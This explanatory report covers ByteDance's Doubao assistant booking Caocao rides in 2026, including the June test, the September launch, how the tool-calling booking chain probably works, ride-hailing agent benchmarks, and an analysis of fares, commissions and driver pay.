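# Booking a taxi inside Doubao, ByteDance's AI assistant

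## What happened in June 2026, and what came of it?

In June 2026, Doubao, an AI assistant app made by the Chinese internet company ByteDance, began letting some users in Beijing and Hangzhou book a car without opening a taxi app. Users state a destination in the chat and confirm the trip, and Caocao Mobility, a Chinese ride-hailing company, supplies the car and driver. On 9 September, Caocao announced a general launch in those two cities and Suzhou.

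### The companies

ByteDance owns TikTok and Douyin, its short-video app in mainland China. Fortune reports that TikTok has more than 1.5 billion monthly users and that the Doubao chatbot started in August 2023, ten months after ChatGPT. Doubao is the name of both the app and the family of language models behind it, which ByteDance offers to other businesses through its Volcano Engine platform. Articles about one can include figures for the other. For example, *豆包能叫车了，AI打车大战正式开打* (2026), from the car site Cheshi (网上车市), reported that Doubao was in more than seven million cars, meaning the model. The ride-booking function is in the app, and Cheshi described hailing a taxi from the dashboard of such a car as still a prospect.

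QuestMobile, a firm that measures app use in China, counted 157 million monthly Doubao users in August 2025 (Chow, *ByteDance chatbot Doubao still China's most popular AI app*). By May 2026, the month before the ride test, its count was 382 million, against 167 million for Alibaba's Qwen and 130 million for DeepSeek (TechNode, 2026). Cheshi's figure of 345 million, from an article of 24 June, was already out of date. Doubao added almost 14 million more users in June, far too many to be explained by the ride test, which was open only to some people in two cities.

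Phoenix (凤凰网) reported the newest count, 419 million users in September 2026, in *红果免费短剧用户量超越豆包，成为抖音集团第二大应用* (2026). The count may include people who reach Doubao through mini-programs, which are small apps that run inside a larger one, so it is only roughly comparable with the May figure. The average user opened Doubao 72 times in September and spent 132.5 minutes in it, down 6.1% and 7.8% from the previous quarter.

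Caocao is a ride-hailing platform, like its much better-known rival Didi. The carmaker Geely incubated the business, which started in 2015 and has been listed in Hong Kong since June 2025. In CaoCao Inc.'s *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), the company reported that it covered 215 cities, with a monthly average of 758,000 active drivers and 44.6 million active users. The user figure is somewhat high because Caocao can't tell when the same person books through several outside apps, and so counts that person more than once. A broker's study from September 2025, *行业呈燎原之势，曹操出行的弯道超车机会在即* (2025), ranked Caocao second among China's shared-mobility platforms. Even so, Doubao had between eight and nine times as many monthly users in May as Caocao averaged over the half-year.

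Those outside apps already matter to Caocao. Travellers in China can book a taxi without installing a taxi app. Chongqing Municipal Government's *Taxi and Online Car-hailing* (2026), a guide for visitors, lists the taxi pages inside WeChat, Alipay and map apps as alternatives. An aggregator is an app that passes ride requests to several ride-hailing platforms for a fee, and Alibaba's map app Amap is the usual example. The broker's study cites a forecast by the consultancy Frost & Sullivan that aggregators could carry 53.9% of China's ride-hailing orders by 2029. Doubao also sits between the passenger and the company that supplies the cars, but it does not yet fit the definition because it has only one supplier.

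A chatbot that orders a car is a simple example of an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks through other software as well as answering questions. To order the car, it needs access to the ride-hailing company's systems. According to Wang Xiaojuan (王小娟), in *曹操出行接入豆包打车灰测 AI助手正探索更多场景*, an article for the financial news site Wallstreetcn, Doubao connects through an API, a defined channel through which one company's software sends requests to another's.

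### The agreement and the test

At a motor-industry exhibition in Hong Kong on 18 June 2026, Caocao presented RoboX, a plan to deploy 100,000 driverless taxis and 100,000 driverless vans by 2030. The same day it signed a framework agreement with Douyin Group, the part of ByteDance under which QuestMobile lists Doubao. Such agreements set out areas of cooperation and usually leave the details for later. CaoCao Mobility (2026) listed two areas, "AI mobility service access" and music recommendations in cars. The announcement suggested that ride-booking might come to a ByteDance app, but it did not name Doubao or give a city or date.

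The press, not either company, broke the rest of the news four days later, on Monday 22 June. Late that morning, Phoenix's *豆包App灰测打车功能，由曹操出行提供服务* (2026) relayed a report from the outlet Dujia that some Doubao users in Beijing and Hangzhou could order a Caocao car from the chat. About an hour later, the technology site Zhidx published a first-hand account, *人在北京，用上豆包打车了* (2026). Its reporter, Jiang Yu (江宇), had the function on a phone in Beijing and ordered a ride to the Wudaokou district without leaving the conversation.

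By the afternoon the subject was on the trending list of Weibo, the Chinese microblogging service, as TechWeb reported in *豆包APP灰测打车功能 由曹操出行提供服务* (2026). TechNode's English-language report, *Bytedance's Doubao expands into ride-hailing with in-app taxi beta test* (2026), said the topic reached the top of that list. However, TechNode's source was the TechWeb article, which said only that the topic made the list.

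Users had come across a beta test, the release of a feature to a limited share of users before a general launch, which Chinese reports call a "grey" test. The developer watches what goes wrong with real customers and then widens the release, changes it or drops it. Nobody has published how many people had access in June; the reports mention only "some users". Wang thought the main purpose was to use real orders to check how accurately the model matches a spoken place name to a point on the map. No company statement supports this journalist's interpretation, but it is reasonable, because a passenger may name only a neighbourhood, such as Wudaokou, while a driver needs a specific place to stop.

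ByteDance seems to have made no public statement about the test. TechWeb relied on users' posts and on Dujia, Phoenix relied on Dujia and other press reports, and Jiang looked at the app on a phone. Wang wrote that the app had "formally" begun the test, which sounds like an announcement, but quoted nobody from ByteDance. Three days later, Lianxian Insight (连线Insight) published *豆包灰测打车背后* (2026), a long analysis of ByteDance's motives, which still had no comment from the company on the test. It did cite a report in the newspaper 21st Century Business Herald that Caocao had given Doubao orders their own label for drivers, with a small bonus attached, which suggests that Caocao had prepared for the test.

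Caocao confirmed in its half-year results that the test was real and that both companies took part. It told investors that it had joined what it calls the Doubao AI ecosystem and had carried out "a limited pilot release in June 2026". It did not say how many riders or rides the pilot involved. Caocao also described itself as one of the "first mobility industry partners", which allows for others, although Cheshi had reported in June that Caocao was the exclusive supplier.

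### The launch in three cities

On 9 September, eleven weeks after the test came to light, Caocao announced that the service was live in Beijing, Hangzhou and Suzhou. Lu Hanzhi (陆涵之) of the business news outlet Yicai reported in *AI可以打车了，它是网约车的新入口还是新噱头？* (2026) that the two companies settled on the partnership in June and went straight into testing.

The announcement described much more than reporters had seen in June. According to IT Home's (IT之家) *曹操出行与豆包联合推出AI打车服务* (2026), when a user asks about a restaurant, a route or somewhere to spend the evening, Doubao may now offer a ride there without being asked. A user who wants a roomy car, or one with the windows opened beforehand, gets a suitable type of vehicle. Passengers can use the chat to set the route, air conditioning, ventilation and style of music before the car arrives, if it is one that Caocao has had built for ride-hailing. In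 parts of Suzhou and Hangzhou, Doubao recommends an accessible car when a user mentions a wheelchair or difficulty walking.

All of this is Caocao's description, and the launch-day coverage repeats it without a test ride. The closest thing to a check is Jiang's trial in June, when the app could leave out taxis on request but could only pass on a request for a woman driver as a note to the platform. The in-car controls are the least clear feature. IT Home, citing the announcement, presented them as available. Chen Weicheng (陈维城) of the Beijing News reported the same day, in *曹操出行携手豆包推出AI打车，北京、杭州、苏州首批上线* (2026), that Caocao would go on to expand AI features "including" smart control of the car. Both can be true if a basic version came first, but neither report shows how much a passenger could adjust on 9 September.

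The claim about accessible cars is easier to believe, at least where supply is concerned. Caocao had more than 1,000 of them in nearly 20 cities at the end of June. Its half-year results give a partial list of those cities, which includes Hangzhou and Suzhou but not Beijing. That fits with the trial leaving Beijing out.

Yicai published two explanations for the choice of cities that do not quite match, both under Lu's name and both from an unidentified person familiar with the matter. In the Chinese article, which addresses the June test, the person said that Beijing and Hangzhou were convenient for testing because the two companies are based there. The English version, Yicai Global's *China's CaoCao Launches AI Ride-Hailing Service With ByteDance's Doubao* (2026), covers all three launch cities. It gives Beijing as ByteDance's headquarters, Suzhou as Caocao's, and Hangzhou as the place where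 Caocao's operating company, Ugo Tech, is registered.

The disagreement is over which city counts as Caocao's home, and there is a case for each. A licence list from Chongqing's transport bureau (重庆市交通局), *关于重庆市《网络预约出租汽车经营许可证》发放情况的公告* (2022), names a Hangzhou company, Youxing Technology, as the operator of the Caocao app. This is very probably the firm that Yicai calls Ugo Tech. The notice in CaoCao Inc.'s *Proposed Granting of General Mandates to Repurchase Shares and to Issue Shares* (2026) shows that Caocao's shareholders also met in Hangzhou in June 2026, in a Geely building. The head office could still be in Suzhou. In either case, the companies began where they had staff close by, so their choice of city is little guide to where demand for the service is strongest. Neither version explains why, if Suzhou is the headquarters, the service didn't start there until September.

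The three cities are also a small share of the 215 where Caocao operates. The company said on launch day that it would extend the service to more cities and look into driverless taxis, but gave no dates. Lu's source also expected more cities and said that Caocao might connect to other AI agents and phone assistants. Any exclusivity was therefore one-sided, since Doubao had one ride-hailing supplier on 9 September while Caocao was free to look for other partners.

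### Since September

The first extension came within a week, to another ByteDance product, the Doubao phone assistant, whose consumer version came out on 14 September. This assistant is for AI phones, is separate from the Doubao app, and is opened with a side button or by voice. Caocao was the first ride-hailing company to connect to it, according to Zhang Yi (张翼) in *曹操出行首批接入豆包手机助手，率先布局“AI+端侧”生态* (2026). Zhang's description of how it works comes from a promotional film, in which the assistant picks up a location from the screen and proposes a ride. Zhang reported nothing new about the Doubao app, where the service was still running in Beijing, Hangzhou and Suzhou.

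No outlet appears to have reported a fourth city, a second supplier or a withdrawal of the service between mid-September and early December 2026. The lack of reports is weak evidence that nothing changed, since ByteDance started the June test without announcing it and could add a city in the same way. It does suggest that neither company has had an expansion it wanted to advertise.

Order numbers are also missing. Caocao's half-year figures end on 30 June, eight days after the first reports of the test. QuestMobile's autumn figures cover use of Doubao as a whole, so they don't show how many of its 419 million users have booked a car.

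## How does Doubao turn a sentence into a booked car?

The fullest public account of a booking dates from 22 June, the day the test came to light, when Jiang Yu of Zhidx typed 打车去五道口 ("take a taxi to Wudaokou") into Doubao and followed the request as far as a live order page. ByteDance has not published the feature's design, so any explanation of how it works has to be inferred from the screens in that trial, brief press reports, and the designs that other developers, especially Didi, have published for similar assistants.

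A language model only produces text, so it can't look up a route, check a price or book a car by itself. Developers get round this with tool calling, in which they give the model a list of functions, each with a name, a description and the inputs it needs. When a message requires one of these functions, the model writes out its name and inputs in a fixed format. Ordinary software then runs the function and adds the result to the conversation, where the model can use it for the next step. Wang's report that Doubao reaches Caocao's cars through an API is consistent with this process, though it doesn't describe the individual calls.

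### From the sentence to an offer

Doubao first has to recognise that the user wants to book a car. "How much is a taxi to Wudaokou?" uses nearly the same words as a booking request but asks only for information. *DiMA* (Ning, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes how Didi handles this in the assistant it added to its app in May 2024. One function sorts each message into one of six intents: creating an order, confirming it, asking about it, cancelling it, asking about company rules, or chatting. About 89% of the messages in Didi's test concerned orders. Doubao's task is probably harder, because people use it for many purposes and few of their messages are likely to be about rides. In the trial, Doubao recognised the request at once, opened the Caocao service and showed a page asking for permission to use the phone's location.

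That permission let Doubao fill in the starting point, which the sentence had left out. Didi's assistant treats a lone place name as the destination and the phone's current position as the start, so a user can type just "Hongyuan" and get a sensible order. Doubao behaved as if it had the same rule. The model only has to detect that the start is missing and call the function that gets the coordinates from the phone.

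For the destination, Doubao turned the neighbourhood's name into exit B South of Wudaokou metro station. The model presumably picks out the place name and passes it to a search function, which finds a specific point in a database of places. In Didi's design, the search returns "Single", "Multiple" or "SearchFailed", and the model may create an order only if the result is "Single" or the user has chosen from the list of matches. As far as Jiang's account shows, Doubao chose one exit without asking the user, so either the search returned a single match or some rule picked the top one.

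The database probably belongs to another company. The e-commerce analyst Chen Liteng told Lu in September that Doubao has no mapping of its own. Caocao is the most likely supplier because it already has to direct its drivers, but no source confirms this.

According to Lianxian Insight, Doubao also picks out the number of passengers and any preference about the car. Developers often treat such details as slots, blanks that the software must fill before it can act. *ReInAgent* (2025), which describes an agent for operating phone apps, gives the example of a Didi ride from Tianjin's airport to a street address. The task has six slots: the app, starting point, destination, departure time, vehicle type and budget. The request fills three, and the agent prompts the user for each of the others.

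Doubao seems to have asked none of those questions in the trial. It evidently defaulted to an immediate departure, and it showed a list of priced options instead of asking about vehicle and budget. This is quicker for the user, who may not know beforehand what types of car Caocao offers.

Caocao's systems then plan the route and estimate the fare, according to Lianxian Insight. The options in the trial included a "long-distance special" (远途特惠), a cheaper standard option (惠选), a "smart white car" (智能大白车) and a premium car (专车). Doubao recommended the long-distance special, at an estimated 17.6 yuan for 7.2 km and 19 minutes. Those figures have to come from the ride-hailing platform, because a model on its own could generate a plausible fare that nobody would honour. It is less clear whether the recommendation came from Caocao's ranking of the options or Doubao's.

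### From the button to the car

The user then presses "confirm" (确认叫车). By then the software must have assembled something like the request below. The field names are illustrative, and the values come from the trial where available.

| Field | Value for the Wudaokou ride | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| `pickup` | Latitude and longitude | The phone, once the user allows it |
| `destination` | Wudaokou station, exit B South, with coordinates | The word "Wudaokou", then a place search |
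| `departure_time` | Now | A default, since the user gave no time |
| `passengers` | 1 | A default |
| `excluded_car_types` | None | The user's sentence |
| `note` | Empty | The user's sentence |
| `car_type` | Long-distance special | The user's choice from the list |
| `quote_id` | A code for the 17.6-yuan estimate | Caocao |

The last field has a precedent in *VoiceAgentBench* (2025), a test for voice assistants that includes an imitation cab service. Its booking function requires an identifier from an earlier cost estimate, so an agent must get an estimate before it can book. The function also takes the coordinates of the pickup and destination, so an agent could price one trip and try to book another unless the server compares the two. A safer design would have the button send the stored offer exactly as the user saw it, without the model rewriting it. Doubao may well work this way, but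 nobody outside the two companies has said so.

Caocao then handles matching and dispatch, which means finding a nearby driver, sending the order and reporting back. Didi's (滴滴) API documentation, hosted on the site Apifox, gives an idea of how much a platform does at this end. It lists separate calls for looking up places, listing car types, estimating the price, checking an order before submission, requesting the trip, waiting for a driver's response, locating the driver and retrieving the bill. Other calls change or cancel the trip after it is ordered. Caocao's API will differ in detail, but the screens in the trial correspond to most of these calls.

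After the confirmation, Jiang stayed in the chat. The order page showed the estimated price, the distance, the expected arrival time, the car's live position and the driver's details. It also had buttons for contacting the driver or cancelling. The language model probably does little at this stage, because ordinary software can update the car's position on a map. At the September launch, users could request a car by voice or text, and Lu reported that payment also takes place inside Doubao.

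The published trial ends at the order page and doesn't describe the pickup or the ride, so it doesn't show whether exit B South was a good place to stop. Wang pointed out that at rush hour or in extreme weather, the service still depends on Caocao having empty cars nearby.

### "No taxi" and "a woman driver"

The second request was harder. Jiang asked for a ride to a culture hall near the north gate of the Summer Palace, giving the street and number, and specified a woman driver and no taxis. Doubao offered only ride-hailing cars, including the long-distance special and the cheaper standard option. The request for a woman driver appeared only as a note on the order.

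In the illustrative request, the first condition puts "taxi" in `excluded_car_types` and the second puts a few words in `note`. The model had to understand both conditions to fill in these fields. It handled them differently because Caocao's system could do different things with each.

In Didi's design, Ning and colleagues define an order as nine items: start, intermediate stop, destination, departure time, arrival time, distance, duration, car type and price. Once the software knows the start and destination, it lists candidate orders with details including car type, price and queue number. If the user has stated a preference, the model returns the numbers of the candidates that satisfy it. For "no taxi", it can drop the candidates marked as taxis, and a price limit would work the same way. The model can't match a request for "a woman driver" because the candidates have no entry for the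 driver's sex.

A woman driver is also hard to guarantee because the user chooses a type of car, usually before the platform has assigned a driver. Caocao would need to apply the condition as a dispatch rule when it searches for someone nearby, which would leave fewer drivers to choose from and might make the passenger wait longer. ByteDance can't add this rule by improving its model, because Caocao has to build it and open it to outside apps.

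Other assistants depend on the supplier's categories too. According to Caixin Global (2026), Xiaodi, Didi's current assistant, translates requests into service tags such as "smooth ride" or "spacious interior". A request that fits a tag can affect which car comes. KrASIA gives the example of a family of six who have to compare vehicle types and guess whether the boot is big enough. An assistant can easily choose a larger car for six people, but it can help with the luggage only if somebody has recorded how much each type of car holds.

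The trial does not settle whether the taxi filter worked, because the options that Zhidx named from the Wudaokou request did not include a taxi either, although that list may have been incomplete. Requesting the same trip with and without the condition would have shown whether Doubao removed anything. Two days later, Cheshi reported the same two conditions and the same result, attributing the request to "a user". The wording is so close that this is probably Jiang's trial again, so it shouldn't count as a second test.

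### What the September launch added

Since the launch on 9 September, Doubao can also suggest a ride itself, for example to a restaurant the user has asked about. The destination is easier to identify in this case, because the restaurant is already a specific place with an address. But the model has to judge whether the user wants to go at all, and when. Someone comparing restaurants for next Saturday doesn't need a car now. A poor suggestion does little harm as long as Doubao doesn't book a car until the user confirms.

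Other additions let the user's words fill in more of the booking's fields. According to Gasgoo's *Cao Cao Mobility Launches AI Ride-Hailing Service with Doubao* (2026), a report in the motor-industry press, phrases such as "extra legroom" or "pre-ventilation" lead Doubao to recommend a premium car or a smart white car. For cabin settings such as pre-ventilation, the car also has to adjust before it arrives.

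For that to work, Doubao has to send the instruction to Caocao, which has to pass it on to the car it assigns, and that car must have been built with remote controls. This may be why a request for ventilation affects the type of car on offer, since the software couldn't control the ventilation in an ordinary car. The process has more steps than the one in the June trial, and one more point where it can fail after the user has confirmed.

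Gasgoo also reports that the system remembers frequent habits and applies them to later rides. This saves users from repeating their preferences, but it also adds settings they didn't ask for this time and may not want, such as a cold car when they are travelling with a baby. The launch reports don't explain whether Doubao shows remembered settings before the user confirms.

Doubao can reliably offer the accessible cars on trial in parts of Suzhou and Hangzhou because accessibility, unlike a driver's gender, is a property of the vehicle, so Caocao can treat it as a car type. The model still has to work out whether the user needs one. "My grandmother uses a wheelchair" calls for an accessible car if she is coming, but not if the user is visiting her alone. IT Home doesn't report what happens when someone in Beijing, or in other parts of the two pilot cities, asks for one. A clear refusal would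 be much better than sending an ordinary car with a note to the driver, since the passenger may be unable to board it.

None of the September reports mentions a filter for the driver's sex.

### Where such chains fail

There are no published error rates for Doubao's bookings. The closest evidence comes from Didi, which has tested assistants that also book taxis in Chinese.

The older of its two studies shows how small errors build up over a conversation. Ning and colleagues examined 10,153 messages that 3,624 people sent to Didi's assistant between late May and late July 2024. Human annotators checked a random quarter of the data and found the order details correct after 93.8% of messages, but correct throughout only 87.1% of conversations, which averaged just under three messages each. When GPT-4o graded the full set, the share of fully correct conversations was 70.3%. That gap is large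 enough to warrant some caution about the 87.1% figure.

In the same work, general-purpose models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, were tested on 500 real ride requests. They correctly understood the trip details less than 80% of the time, and did worse still on arrival times. Didi therefore gave date arithmetic to a separate tool. For a request made on 28 August 2024 for the Friday of the following week, the model only had to write "1 week later, Fri", and the tool worked out 6 September. Having separate functions for creating, changing and cancelling orders mattered even more. Without them, the share of simulated Shanghai conversations with every order correct fell from 96.2% to 23.3%. Those models are now old, but the result is good reason to think that Doubao's reliability depends on its functions as well as its model.

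In the second and much more recent study, *RideWay*, Han, Fang and colleagues (2026) built a simulated ride-hailing service with 26 tools, of which 18 look things up and eight make changes, such as creating or cancelling a ride. They wrote 58 tasks and gave each of 24 language models three attempts at each task, or 4,176 attempts in total. GPT-4.1 played the passenger. Three other models judged whether each attempt met the task's requirements, and they agreed with a human checker in 68 of 75 sampled cases.

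The best performer, MiMo v2.5 Pro, succeeded in 87.4% of its attempts. It solved 96.6% of the tasks at least once in three tries, but only 77.6% all three times. The lower figure matters more to a passenger, who wants the same request to work every time. The six best models together solved 93.7% of the tasks at least once and 71.0% every time.

Difficulty varied widely between tasks. The easiest, which resembles the Wudaokou request, had a success rate of 87.5% across all the models. Its label suggests an immediate ride from the user's current position. The hardest had a rate of 12.5%. Its label, "taxi_pref_dismiss", suggests that the passenger rejects or withdraws a preference about taxis during the conversation. Small, weak models only partly explain the low rate. Of the 24 models, 12 succeeded in more than 70% of their attempts overall, but only six solved this task even once, so at least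 half of the stronger models failed it in all three attempts.

Successful attempts could still be clumsy. On a trip to a McDonald's, one small model guessed the location wrong five times before it used the destination the passenger had given. On an airport pickup, Kimi K2.6 asked for the same address three times after the passenger had twice told it to handle the matter. While planning several errands before a flight, Qwen 3.7 Max cancelled and rebooked the first leg.

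To measure this sort of friction, Han and colleagues asked annotators to judge which of two successful conversations was more efficient, over many such pairs, and derived a score from the answers. A failed attempt scores zero. A success starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.88 for each tool call, and by 0.78 for each message to the user, beyond what human agents typically needed for the same task. By this formula, the airport pickup scores about 0.16 despite ending in a correct booking. An unnecessary question lowers the score roughly twice as much as an unnecessary search, so the formula favours Doubao's habit in the trial of looking up a likely answer and showing it, with few questions.

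One of the paper's examples shows the risk of taking that too far. A passenger wanted a non-smoking male driver, then changed the time of the ride. One agent made five tool calls and lost the preference when it changed the booking. Another made ten, searched for a driver again and restored the preference. The first agent scored higher, but the human annotator preferred the second. Both attempts had already passed the panel of judges, so the benchmark counted a booking with a missing preference as a success. The simulated service had a tool for matching drivers, so the agent was at fault for losing the preference. In Doubao, even a perfect agent could fail to meet a driver preference, because Caocao had no filter for it.

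It is unclear how far these results apply to Doubao. None of the 24 models tested came from ByteDance, though its Seed 2.0 Lite was one of the judges. The test also left out modes with hidden reasoning and went no further than models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, so the best systems of December 2026 would probably do better. But real bookings may be harder than the simulated ones, in which passengers always answered and cars did not get stuck in traffic.

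### What the confirmation step catches

In every account of the June test, the user checks the details before Caocao sends a car, which Phoenix describes as a single tap. This is a strong safeguard against the most obvious mistakes, because if Doubao mishears a place name, mistakes a question for a request or picks an expensive car, the user can see the error on the screen and stop the booking. Jiang's wording leaves it unclear whether the user also had to approve the start and destination before the list of cars appeared. If so, the user had two chances to catch a wrong address.

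The check catches only errors that the user can recognise. Someone who knows Wudaokou can tell whether exit B South is convenient. A visitor probably can't, and is also more likely to have typed only the name of the neighbourhood. The pickup point can also be wrong if the phone places the passenger on the other side of a wide road.

Omissions are harder to spot than mistakes. In the example of the non-smoking driver, a confirmation page could show the right time, route and price even if the agent had lost the preference. The user would have to remember the condition to notice it was missing. Doubao could reduce this risk by repeating every condition on the page and marking each as guaranteed or only requested. This would have helped in the trial, where one condition was a filter and the other was a note. The page also can't show whether the same ride is cheaper elsewhere. Cheshi reported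 one comparison in which it was cheaper in Caocao's own app.

Caocao assigns the driver after the user confirms the booking, so the user cannot check when confirming whether the note about a woman driver had any effect. The order page later shows the driver's details and a cancel button, which let the user check again. This second check comes at a worse time, because a driver may already be on the way and a passenger who cancels has to start again.

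Asking a question before the offer would prevent some of these errors. "Which part of Wudaokou?" takes a few seconds to answer and would help the visitor more than a confirmation button does. Han and colleagues acknowledge that measuring efficiency can push developers to cut questions even when asking would serve the user better. It is probably better to ask only when the possible answers are far apart, such as two places with the same name on opposite sides of Beijing. Two exits of the same station may not justify a question.

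## What does a ride through Doubao cost, and who is paid?

A short ride booked through Doubao in June 2026 cost about a third more than the same ride in Caocao's own app, according to the only published comparison that gives figures. On an average Caocao ride, most of the money goes to the driver, and a smaller sum goes to the outside app that brought the order, if there was one. Neither Caocao nor ByteDance has published how much, if anything, ByteDance earns from a ride.

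### One trip, two prices

In a comparison that Cheshi reported on 24 June, Doubao offered a 2.5 km trip at 14 yuan in a standard car (惠选) and 17 yuan in a more expensive class (优选). Caocao's app offered them at 10.5 and 12.9 yuan, so Doubao's prices were 3.5 and 4.1 yuan higher, or 33% and 32%. The sums are small, since 14 yuan is just over two US dollars at the exchange rate in KrASIA's *CaoCao Mobility looks to robotaxis for growth* (2026).

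One trip is too little evidence for a general rule. Cheshi attributed the figures to people who had tried the service, but didn't give the city, the time of day or whether the same person made both requests, any of which could change the fare. Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride* (2026), for which 174 volunteers priced dozens of routes in 18 US states, found that Uber and Lyft customers saw very different prices for the same ride ordered at the same time. If Caocao also prices rides this way, which it may not, quotes on two people's phones could differ by several yuan even if Doubao added nothing.

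In *豆包学会了打车，却还没学会挣钱* (2026), the technology column Xiangxianzhi (象先志) cited a reporter from the outlet Red Star Capital (红星资本局) who also found Doubao more expensive for the same start and destination. The column gave no prices. It appeared four hours before Cheshi's article, so both may well describe the same trip.

The fare for the ride Jiang ordered to Wudaokou on 22 June can't be compared with the price in Caocao's own app, because Jiang didn't report one. The ride cost 17.6 yuan for 7.2 km, or 2.4 yuan per kilometre, compared with 5.6 yuan per kilometre for the 2.5 km trip. But it was in a class meant for longer journeys, and short rides usually cost more per kilometre because the fare includes a starting charge.

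No new comparison seems to have appeared since the September launch, so it isn't clear whether the gap has closed. The closest evidence is from launch day, when the analyst Chen Liteng told Lu that Doubao's weaknesses included poor integration of payment and membership. If membership benefits don't carry over, coupons may not either, although Chen didn't mention them. Chen also said that passengers mainly want the best route at the lowest price, and that AI booking can't yet give them that.

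One person with one Caocao account could run a better test at little cost by opening both apps at the same moment for twenty or thirty trips, recording every coupon, and comparing the final bills as well as the estimates.

### Coupons or commission?

Cheshi gave two reasons for the gap but named no source for either. It said passengers couldn't use Caocao's coupons in Doubao, including those for new customers, for spending above a threshold and for distance travelled. It also said Doubao took a commission for bringing in the customer, which pushed up the fare.

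Coupons could explain the whole gap. A quarter off Doubao's prices gives 10.5 and 12.75 yuan, within 0.15 yuan of the prices in Caocao's app. A flat coupon fits less well, because it would take the same amount off both fares. If coupons were the reason, Doubao's passengers paid Caocao's ordinary price and missed a discount. Somebody new to Caocao with an unused welcome coupon would miss out on more than a regular customer who had already used theirs. Xiangxianzhi also considered coupons a possible reason.

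The commission is harder to check because ByteDance has published no rate for rides. Since 10 August, it has charged about 12% on hotel bookings made through Doubao's channel on Douyin's local-services platform, made up of an 11.4% software service fee and a 0.6% payment fee, according to TechNode's *Doubao Introduces a 12% Service Fee for Hotel Bookings* (2026). On a 14-yuan ride, 12% would be 1.68 yuan, less than half of the 3.5-yuan gap. The commission would have to be 25% of the fare to account for the whole gap.

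This calculation gives the scale of a plausible fee, not the actual split. The hotel charge began seven weeks after the June comparison, and hotels can often afford a higher commission than taxis. ByteDance may also have charged Caocao nothing during the test.

Caocao's payments to other apps suggest a lower rate than the hotel fee. In 2024, aggregators supplied 85.4% of its rides by value, according to Xiangxianzhi, which cites Caocao's share prospectus. Its rides were worth 16.95 billion yuan in total, and it paid 1,046.3 million yuan in commissions that year, according to CaoCao's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2025*. The commissions were therefore about 7.2% of the value of the rides from aggregators. Caocao would have had little reason to pay 25%, more than three times that rate, to an app that was still testing the service.

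The true explanation could be a mixture. Doubao might have taken 12%, and Caocao might also have raised the fare by 2 yuan to cover the bonus that drivers reportedly received for each Doubao order. Subtracting both from Doubao's prices leaves 10.32 and 12.96 yuan, which fits the prices in Caocao's app about as well as the 25% coupon does. It is easy to find an explanation that fits only two fares.

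When a passenger books in Caocao's own app, Caocao pays no commission to an aggregator, so it can spend part of the saving on a coupon and keep the rest. It has much less reason to give a coupon to someone who books through Doubao, especially if it pays ByteDance for the order.

Cheshi didn't report the price in Caocao's app before any coupon, which would largely settle why the two fares differed. If that price was also 14 yuan, coupons explain the gap. If it was lower, Doubao's fare included something extra, perhaps a commission.

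### What the driver receives

Phoenix reported that drivers received an extra 2 yuan for each Doubao order during the June test. According to Xiangxianzhi, a message in the driver's app identified the job as a Doubao order and promised a 2-yuan "platform surprise service fee" for careful service.

Xiangxianzhi wasn't sure that the message was genuine, because subsidizing passengers seemed to make more commercial sense at that stage. The doubt is reasonable, particularly if passengers were paying more than in Caocao's app. But a bonus for drivers can be useful during a test, because a driver who expects extra money may be more willing to phone the passenger and sort out the problem if the assistant has chosen a poor place to stop.

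It is also unclear who paid for the bonus. Lianxian Insight, citing the 21st Century Business Herald, called it a platform reward, and in an app for Caocao's drivers "platform" most naturally means Caocao. ByteDance could have reimbursed Caocao, though. Coverage of the September launch doesn't mention the bonus, so it may have ended with the test.

Caocao's drivers earned an average of 35.7 yuan an hour in 2024, 1.1% less than the year before, according to Bamboo Works, a site that covers Chinese companies. At that rate, the 2 yuan bonus is worth a little over three minutes' work.

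It matters more to Caocao, which makes very little on each ride. Its results for 2026 leave out the number of orders, so the latest figures per ride come from the first half of 2025. In that period CaoCao handled 379.5 million orders, worth 28.9 yuan each on average. Dividing its revenue and main costs by the number of orders gives the following:

| First half of 2025 | Yuan per order (rounded) |
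|---|---|
| Average value of an order | 28.90 |
| Revenue that Caocao recorded from rides | 22.66 |
| Drivers' earnings and incentives | 18.31 |
| Commissions to aggregators, spread over all orders | 1.94 |
| Left for all other costs | 2.40 |

Order value is higher than revenue, probably because companies usually count it before discounts and often include taxes and tolls. Drivers received 63% of the order value but 81% of the revenue. Both percentages are correct, so a claim about how much of the fare a platform takes means little unless readers know whether it is based on order value or revenue.

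The 2.40 yuan has to cover insurance, batteries, wear on Caocao's own cars, staff and interest. Caocao made a loss, so it wasn't enough. A 2-yuan bonus on every order would use up most of it. Caocao could afford that in a small test, or if Doubao's passengers paid more because they had no coupons, but probably not across its whole business. The bonus is close to the 1.94 yuan per order that Caocao spent on aggregators, so if ByteDance charged no commission in June, a Doubao order with a bonus cost Caocao roughly as much to obtain as an average order.

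Drivers' share of revenue was almost the same a year later, at 81.1%. In the first half of 2026, CaoCao Inc. paid drivers 7.95 billion yuan, 14.3% more than a year earlier. But the average number of monthly active drivers rose by 36.8%, from 554,000 to 758,000, so average pay fell from 2,090 yuan per driver per month to about 1,750.

These averages are far too low to be full-time wages. They probably include many people who drive only occasionally or work mainly for another platform, and more such drivers would lower the average without reducing anyone's hourly pay. Still, the fall fits Xiangxianzhi's description of a market with too many cars, where the price per kilometre has dropped and officials have repeatedly warned people about entering the trade. Over the same period, Caocao's penalties for vehicles and drivers without the required permits rose from 6.5 million to 29.8 million yuan.

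In such a market, drivers need extra passengers more than a bonus. Doubao helps them if it brings in people who would otherwise have taken the metro or a Didi car. If it only moves Caocao's existing customers to Doubao, the driver gains 2 yuan at most.

### Caocao and the aggregators

Caocao relies on outside apps that people already use because it is much smaller than Didi. Xiangxianzhi put Didi's share of the Chinese market at more than 70% and Caocao's, the second largest, in the mid-single digits. People open Didi because a car is nearly always available, and drivers work for Didi because the passengers are there. A much smaller platform finds it hard to offer either side the same assurance.

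That reliance grew quickly. In 2022, about half of the value of Caocao's rides came through its own app, according to Xiangxianzhi. In 2024, all of its own channels together accounted for only 14.6%.

Caocao's commissions to aggregators also rose, by 49.6% in 2025 to 1,564.8 million yuan, while the value of its rides rose by 38.2%. In the first half of 2026, commissions rose by 12.4%, to 829.4 million yuan, and the value of rides rose by 13.6%, so commissions fell slightly as a share of ride value.

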